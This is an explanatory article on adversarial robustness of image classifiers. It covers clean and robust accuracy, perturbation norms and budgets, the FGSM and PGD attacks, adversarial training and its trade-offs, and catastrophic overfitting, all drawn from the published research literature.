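# Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how to report robustness across attack strengths

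## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly changes its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns models that assign each input to one class from a fixed list (classifiers), especially image classifiers. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under every change an attacker may make, up to a stated size. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model themselves.

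An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint noise to the photograph, which they had computed from the image classifier GoogLeNet. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the pictures with GoogLeNet's confidence in each label, which was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model.

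### Threat models, norms and budgets

With no limits, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the changed answer would be correct. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has at most its outputs or some of its training data. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

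What the attacker may change is usually a matter of size, and measuring size takes a norm. Let δ be the list of changes to an image's values, one entry for each colour channel of each pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is Euclidean length, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. As p grows without bound, only the largest change matters, which gives ℓ∞. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the entries that differ from zero. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel with three altered colour channels counts once, while some authors count each channel value separately.

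The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the threat model allows, measured in the chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value in the image, each by at most ε. An ℓ0 budget lets the attacker alter a few values as much as they like. ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets lie in between, since the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures, each with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Two changes to one of these pictures show how much the choice of norm matters.

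| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 (values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |

The two changes are almost the same size in ℓ2, but the second is about 32 times as large as the first in ℓ∞, and the first is about a thousand times as large as the second in ℓ0. A budget therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its norm.

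The unit 8/255 comes from image files. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. One step of the original scale is then 1/255, or about 0.004, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, while a value of 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11, because the result must still be a valid image. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, flags several entries whose developers used 0.031 instead, which is about 7.9/255. The panda's ε of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally, so it is not a fraction of the 0-to-1 scale.

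*RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), adopted the customary budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These budgets are meant to be too small to change an image's true class. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, by contrast, can turn any image plain grey, so that no classifier can do better than guess. Researchers don't generally defend these norms as a good model of human sight. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and its main advantage is that it is precise enough to measure.

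### The two accuracies as formulas

Take a test set of N inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f. Write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then

clean accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every valid δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

By definition, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted changes always include no change at all (δ = 0), so any input that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also can never rise as the budget ε grows, because every change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

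*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses robust accuracy in terms of distance. An input's distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, and robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance is larger than ε. Suppose a test set has five images. The model already gets one wrong, so its distance is 0, and the other four have ℓ∞ distances of 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 20/255. Clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 2/255, 40% at 4/255, 20% at 8/255 and zero from 20/255 on. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robust accuracy curve, which starts at clean accuracy and steps down each time ε reaches another image's distance.

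Nobody can compute the true curve for a large network. Even for a network with a single layer, Croce and colleagues note, finding exact robust accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that survive. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the count is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, bounds it from below.)

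Many papers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and its denominator varies. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by the whole test set and counts inputs the model already misclassified as successes, so success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%. If a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 4,500 of those, robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% by the first convention and 55% by the second.

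### How the standard attacks work

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label y. An attacker turns this around, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in a single step:

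x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

1. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
3. Move every value by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip the result to the valid range, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

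Under an ℓ∞ budget, using only the sign of each gradient component is the right choice if the loss is close to linear near x, because each input value can change by up to ε independently and changing it by less gains nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε, which is why invisible changes to thousands of inputs can have a large combined effect.

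Real networks bend, and the gradient at the starting image can be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ that only means clipping each change to between −ε and +ε. Take a pixel value of 100, a budget of eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale and α equal to two. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, say 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which projection pulls back to 108, and there it stays unless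 the sign flips. The attacker can repeat the whole run from other random points, and a single success in any run counts the image as broken.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. The conjecture concerned the attacks of the day and fairly well-behaved networks. In some models, adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them, a problem known as gradient masking.

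FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, in which the evaluator picks ε and the attack looks for any error within that limit. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, has no preset ε and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Fixed-budget attacks maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, while minimum-norm attacks minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, which may be larger than the true minimum but never smaller. An evaluator can convert these distances into a fixed-budget result by discarding every adversarial example above the chosen limit. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents a minimum-norm attack for ℓ0, does this to compare its attack with fixed-budget ones.

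### Adversarial training

The same attacks serve as a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for parameters with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of that data:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of { the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

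In each round, the trainer approximates the inner maximum by running an attack, usually PGD, on a batch of images. The trainer then works toward the outer minimum by updating the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) calculates that N attack steps make training about N times slower than usual. If the attack found the exact maximum, a very low loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the model on those images. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the trained model still needs testing. The trainer also has to choose a norm and an ε in advance, and the model learns to resist changes of that kind and size.

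Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, the model of Mądry and colleagues with 87.14% and 44.04%, and its top entry with 93.68% and 73.71%. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy against PGD. The leaderboard's figure for their model is lower, as expected from a stronger search, because it uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

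### Budget and effort

A "stronger attack" can mean one with a larger perturbation budget or one with more attack effort, which is the computation the attacker uses for iterations, restarts or queries to the model. Usage varies in the literature. Dong and colleagues reserve "attack strength" for iterations and queries, while Scionis and colleagues use "perturbation strength" to mean the budget.

Raising ε changes the threat model. The attacker may now make changes that were previously ruled out, so true robust accuracy may fall. Raising the number of iterations keeps the threat model the same and gives a better estimate of robust accuracy under it. If a model scores 60% at 8/255 against ten steps of PGD and 50% against a hundred, its robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 50%, and the first figure was an overestimate. Carlini and colleagues see little sense in limiting a white-box attacker's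 computation in the threat model, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. In a black-box attack, the attacker must send each trial input to someone else's model, so the number of queries can be a real limit that belongs in the threat model. Partly for this reason, *BlackboxBench* (2023) varies the norm budget and the query budget separately. It also reports that some attacks built on a substitute model get worse with more iterations.

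The effort an attack uses also needs a unit. Cinà and colleagues count queries, where each forward pass (computing the output) and each backward pass (computing the gradient) is one query, because an iteration takes more computation in some attacks than in others. The PGD test that Wong and colleagues used, with 50 iterations and 10 restarts, takes about 1,000 queries per image.

A leaderboard row gives clean accuracy, along with robust accuracy at one budget, in one norm, against one set of attacks. Scionis and colleagues observe that guidelines have long recommended reporting the full curve of robust accuracy against ε, while benchmarks still evaluate models at a single ε. Someone who tests a classifier has to decide which budgets and norms to cover, how much effort to spend at each, and whether to summarize the results in a single number, knowing that readers will use it to choose between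 models.

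## Why equal clean accuracy does not mean equal robustness

A classifier with two classes divides the space of possible inputs into two regions, separated by its decision boundary. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each test input lies on, so an input barely on the correct side counts as much as one far from the boundary. Robust accuracy also depends on distance, because an attacker with budget ε can push an input across any boundary within ε of it. Two models can classify the same test inputs correctly but differ in robust accuracy because the inputs lie much closer to one model's boundary than to the other's. With more than two classes, the relevant distance is to the nearest region assigned to a wrong class.

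### The distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each input value, and it answers +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. The best ℓ∞ attack on it is the FGSM step, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The input reaches the boundary when this shift equals the size of the score, so

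ℓ∞ distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the matching results for other norms. The numerator stays the same, while the denominator becomes ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 distance and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 distance. Doubling w and b doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the distances stay the same. The more the classifier relies on many small contributions, the larger ‖w‖₁ is compared with the score, and the shorter the ℓ∞ distance.

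### Two classifiers that tie at 95%

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial data distribution for which clean and robust accuracy can be calculated by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is drawn independently from N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean, ηy, that is close to zero but has the same sign as the label. One weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the average of thousands is informative because averaging cancels most of the noise.

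This illustration uses p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.01645, chosen so that two simple classifiers have the same clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues mostly use a larger η, which raises the second classifier's clean accuracy above 99%.

The strong-feature classifier uses only x₁ and outputs its sign, which gives a clean accuracy of 95%. Since x₁ is always +1 or −1, every input is at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 1 from the decision boundary, so robust accuracy stays at 95% for every ε below 1.

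The averaging classifier answers with the sign of the weak features' average. That average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so it has the correct sign with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(1.645) = 95%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its weights are all 1/d and add up to 1, so an input's ℓ∞ distance is simply the size of the average, typically about 0.016. An attacker who moves every weak feature by ε moves the average by ε too, which gives

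robust accuracy at ε = Φ((η − ε)√d)

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Strong-feature classifier | Averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 95% | 95% |
| η/2 ≈ 0.008 | 95% | 79% |
| η ≈ 0.016 | 95% | 50% |
| 2η ≈ 0.033 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% |

At ε = 2η, the attacker changes each weak feature by about a thirtieth of its ordinary random variation, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

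Which of the two classifiers is more robust depends on the norm and the budget, even though their clean accuracy is equal. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve of accuracy against budget. The factor between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 is 1 for the strong-feature classifier and 100 for the averaging classifier. A typical input therefore lies about 1.6 from the averaging classifier's boundary in ℓ2, compared with 1 from the strong-feature classifier's. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.1, the averaging classifier still scores 71%, while the strong-feature classifier scores zero.

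### When the data force a trade-off

A classifier can also use both kinds of feature. In the illustration, the best possible weighting of the two reaches 98.3% clean accuracy, but only about 21% robust accuracy at 2η. Tsipras and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable for this distribution:

*Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p) against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η.*

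The proof uses an attack with a budget of 2η, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and so moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class. An attacked input from class +1 usually has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1, and the classifier must answer +1 to get it right. But the same combination also occurs in clean data, when an input from class −1 has a wrong strong feature, and there the answer +1 is a mistake. At p = 0.95 the combination is 19 times as common under attack as in clean data (0.95 against 0.05), so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error.

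A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the cap is also 95%, which adds no restriction because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy anyway. Both classifiers in the table have 95% clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies at the same budget are 95% and 5%. The theorem limits the robust accuracy of very accurate classifiers on this distribution, but it doesn't apply to budgets below 2η, and it gives the same cap for any two classifiers with 95% clean accuracy.

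People often confuse the claim that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness with the stronger claim that there is a forced trade-off between the two. A forced trade-off means that, for particular data and a particular attack budget, no possible classifier can do well on both measures. The weaker claim only requires that models with the same clean accuracy can differ in robustness, so it would hold even without a forced trade-off. If some classifier scored 99% on both measures, another could still score 99% on clean data and zero under attack.

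### Whether real data force it

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, respond directly to Tsipras and colleagues, starting with the distance between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. The usual perturbation budget is 0.031. In the other three image datasets they examined, the smallest separation was also at least three times the budget, after they excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

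If every class lies at least 2r from every other, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. Such a change leaves an input within r of its own class and more than r from all the others. This result does not apply to the artificial distribution because its classes overlap. Its strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and a normal distribution has no outer limit, so some inputs from the two classes lie arbitrarily close together.

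Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in these datasets, not the full distributions they come from. The ideal classifier also needs the distance to every possible member of a class, which no training set supplies. Their result shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for separated data, but not how to train one, and the networks they trained still lost clean accuracy when they gained robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 83.51% and 43.51%.

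They trace the loss of clean accuracy to poor generalization from training images to new ones. The adversarially trained network classified 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 44% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the loss. With TRADES, a relative of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability near the decision boundary, dropout raised clean accuracy on the house-number images of SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Clean accuracy was still below the 96.66% of the best ordinary network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar diagnosis and stresses the amount of training data.

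The disagreement is about whether unlimited data would remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the artificial distribution more data would not help, because the distribution itself creates the trade-off. If Yang and colleagues are right about photographs, more data and better training should eventually remove it. The separation measurements make a forced trade-off look unlikely for the standard image collections at the usual perturbation budgets. In practice the trade-off remains, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats it as a difficulty that trainers have to manage.

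### Why ordinary training picks the fragile solution

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, the networks people train may get their accuracy from fragile features. They prove this on their distribution for the support vector machine, a standard linear method. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, training for clean performance gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy against perturbations of size up to 2η. Training on the worst-case loss gives clean and robust accuracy of p.

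In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the same thing in photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change. To test whether useful but fragile features exist, they took training images, picked a random target class for each one, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output that class. They then relabelled each image with its target. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person, such as a dog labelled "truck". A new network trained on these images nevertheless did well on the original test set with its correct labels. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs, although people don't see them.

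Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network away from fragile features, because a fragile feature lowers the clean loss as much as a sturdy one that predicts the label equally well. Fragile features aren't the only source of vulnerability, though. Ilyas and colleagues note that other researchers have constructed adversarial examples that don't rely on them.

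### Trained models with matching clean accuracy

Real networks show the same pattern as the two artificial classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both report networks with nearly identical clean accuracy and very different robust accuracy. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the same for a 100-class version of ImageNet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) also report it in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which lists 21 robust ImageNet models tested on the same 1,000 images.

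| Images and budget | Source | Less robust model (clean / robust) | More robust model (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Tsipras and colleagues | 99.31% / 29.45% | 99.36% / 95.05% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.005 | Yang and colleagues | 93.47% / 7.89% | 93.44% / 52.62% |
| ImageNet100, 0.25 (presumably ℓ2) | *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* | 79.00% / 45.92% | 79.28% / 73.60% |
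| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Reznik and colleagues | 75.3% / 38.8% | 75.0% / 53.6% |

In the first three rows, the less robust model had ordinary training, and the more robust one had adversarial training or, on Restricted ImageNet, a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each image. All the robust figures are upper bounds. The 52.62% is probably the loosest, since it comes from only ten steps of PGD. The last row compares two robustly trained models under AutoAttack. A third model in the same list has 75.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy.

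Networks trained by the same method can also have similar clean accuracy but different robustness. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST in the ordinary way. The smaller network reached 99.20% clean accuracy and 59.83% robust accuracy at an attack strength of 0.1, while the larger reached 99.51% and 86.01%. On ImageNet100, an ordinarily trained VGG-16 has 82.52% clean accuracy and 41.36% robust accuracy, while an ordinarily trained DenseNet-161 has 83.30% and 57.48%.

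Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks of the same design that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an image can alter the network's answer, on 100 images per network. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks. A failed proof doesn't mean an adversarial example exists, so some of this spread may reflect how easy each network is to analyse. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of 0.986, so the spread isn't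 due to the choice of images.

### Underspecification

The general name for this problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with similar scores on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that wasn't used in training. If that score is the only criterion for selecting among those models, the selection is arbitrary, and any behaviour the score doesn't measure is left to chance.

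They tested this by training sets of models that were identical except for details such as the random seed, checking that the held-out scores matched, and then running stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. They did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and in every area the matched models behaved differently on the stress tests. For example, image classifiers differed in their sensitivity to pixelation, and medical models differed in their sensitivity to the type of camera. D'Amour's later comment, *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), reports that stress test results sometimes varied about ten times as much as test scores. Most of these tests used no attacker, so they support the general point more than the specific one about adversarial examples.

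D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which good held-out performance conflicts with the desired behaviour. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues describes a structural conflict, while the tie at 95% is a case of underspecification. In a structural conflict, identically trained models should all share the same defect, and fixing it reduces accuracy. When the problem is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models may already behave well, and the task is to find them or train towards them. Equally accurate models can also fail on different attacked inputs. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proposes to exploit this by rotating among several models, so that an adversarial example built for one is less likely to work on the next.

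### What large collections of models show

The first large comparison seemed to show that accuracy and robustness pull in opposite directions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 well-known ImageNet networks, none of them with adversarial training, and measured the average size of the change that each attack needed. For the best trade-offs in the set they fitted the line

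ℓ∞ distance = (2.9 · ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 6.2) / 100

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% clean accuracy, and about 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network, with 82.7%. Each halving of the error rate lowers the value by about 0.02.

The fit covers only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier, which no other network beat on both measures. A Pareto frontier slopes downwards by construction, so the line can't establish a trade-off by itself. The relation is loose once the other networks are included. MobileNet-0.50, a small network for phones with 59.1% clean accuracy, was among the most vulnerable, while AlexNet, whose clean accuracy was two points lower, was the most robust. Su and colleagues found that networks of the same family had similar robustness whatever their size, and concluded that design matters more than size.

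The results differ for adversarially trained models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 such models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The last column of the table gives the average difference in clean accuracy between a robust model and its ordinary counterpart.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Mean clean, ten most robust | Gap to ordinary model (points) |
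|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 93.65% | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 93.80% | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 74.87% | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 77.94% | −8.52 |

About half of the robust models are compared with an ordinary model of a related design, because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact design. With exact matches only, the gaps in clean accuracy range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models have higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. So robust training has nearly always lowered clean accuracy so far, and it has done so more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes to confuse, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

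Among robust models, however, higher clean accuracy tends to go with higher robustness. On all four rankings, the ten most robust models have higher clean accuracy than the average robust model, by two to eight points. Across the 21 ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues list, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.82. A likely reason is that better network designs, longer training and more data improve both. The relation therefore looks negative when a comparison mixes ordinary and robust models, but positive when it includes only robust ones.

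### When clean accuracy is informative

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a low clean accuracy rules out high robustness without any attack. A very high clean accuracy can also suggest low robustness. The highest clean accuracy among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 is 95.23%, while the best ordinary models reach 99.5%. Without other information, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore probably has little robustness at that budget. This inference is based only on models trained so far, and it would fail if someone trained a robust model with clean accuracy that high.

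Among models with similar training, clean accuracy roughly predicts which are more robust. In a linear fit to the 21 ImageNet models, robust accuracy rises about two points for each point of clean accuracy, and models typically fall about four points from the line. The fit can separate a model at 70% clean accuracy from one at 79%, but it can't rank the three at 75%, whose robust accuracies are spread over 15 points. The ranking also can't be assumed to hold at budgets where it hasn't been checked. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlated models' scores on many benchmarks with their robust accuracy at three budgets and found that some of the correlations changed considerably as the budget grew. Even within a single model's training, robust accuracy can collapse while clean accuracy stays high.

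## Training runs in which clean accuracy hides a change in robustness

Trainers usually measure accuracy after every epoch, or full pass through the training data, but they can miss a large loss of robustness if they measure only clean accuracy. This happens in adversarial training in two ways. In catastrophic overfitting, the network adapts to a weak training attack and robust accuracy drops to almost zero within a few epochs. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images declines gradually while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving.

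### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues tried adversarial training with the single step of FGSM to avoid the computation that PGD's many steps require. They trained a mid-sized network, a PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, varying the starting point and size of the FGSM step. They then attacked each trained network using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts and averaged the results over three random seeds.

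| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

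Starting from a random point instead of zero changed clean accuracy by 0.14 points and robust accuracy by 44 points. In the table, the network with the highest clean accuracy has zero robust accuracy, and the network with the lowest clean accuracy has the highest robust accuracy.

Wong and colleagues suspect that the failed runs trained on too narrow a range of perturbations. From a zero start, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly 8/255 up or down, so the network never trains on anything in between. A random start supplies intermediate perturbations by first shifting each value by between −8 and +8 (in units of 1/255). If the gradient then points upwards, a step of 8 followed by clipping leaves about half of the values at the limit of +8 and spreads the rest between 0 and +8. A step of 16 leaves them all at +8 after clipping, so the random start no longer adds variety, and the collapse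 returns. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful perturbations tended to lie inside the permitted range, whereas on a healthy network they lay mostly near its edge.

Testing with FGSM doesn't reveal the problem either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed a zero-start run on CIFAR-10 epoch by epoch. Around epoch 13, accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed, while accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped on both training and test images.

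To find out why, they shortened the FGSM perturbation to various fractions of its full length. Before the collapse, longer perturbations caused more errors. Afterwards, the most damaging length was about 20% of the full step, or roughly 1.6/255 per value, and accuracy recovered at longer lengths. A region of misclassified inputs had formed close to the original image, and the full FGSM step passed over it. Robust accuracy at 8/255 also counts errors from smaller perturbations, so it was close to zero even though FGSM accuracy was high.

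Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated the part of the run where the collapse occurred, measuring after each batch. PGD accuracy fell from normal to zero in about 250 batches, a little more than one epoch of 196 batches. They also found a slower collapse with DeepFool, a different one-step attack that estimates where the decision boundary is and steps just past it. In that run, accuracy began to decline at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65.

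Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with little computation by running five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. They stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. The zero-start run ended with 71.14% clean and 38.86% robust accuracy, and the run with a step of 16/255 ended with 70.93% and 40.38%. Because training ended early, these networks are about 15 points less accurate on clean images than their collapsed successors, so selecting by clean accuracy would favor the collapsed networks.

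### Whether fast training still fails this way

A random start reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. A step size of 10/255 worked best for Wong and colleagues in 30-epoch runs, but it eventually led to collapse in the 200-epoch runs in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who also trained for 200 epochs, saw collapse at every step size above 8/255. Chance also affects the outcome. With an older kind of random start on MNIST, Wong and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 34.58% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, which suggests that some runs failed and others did not.

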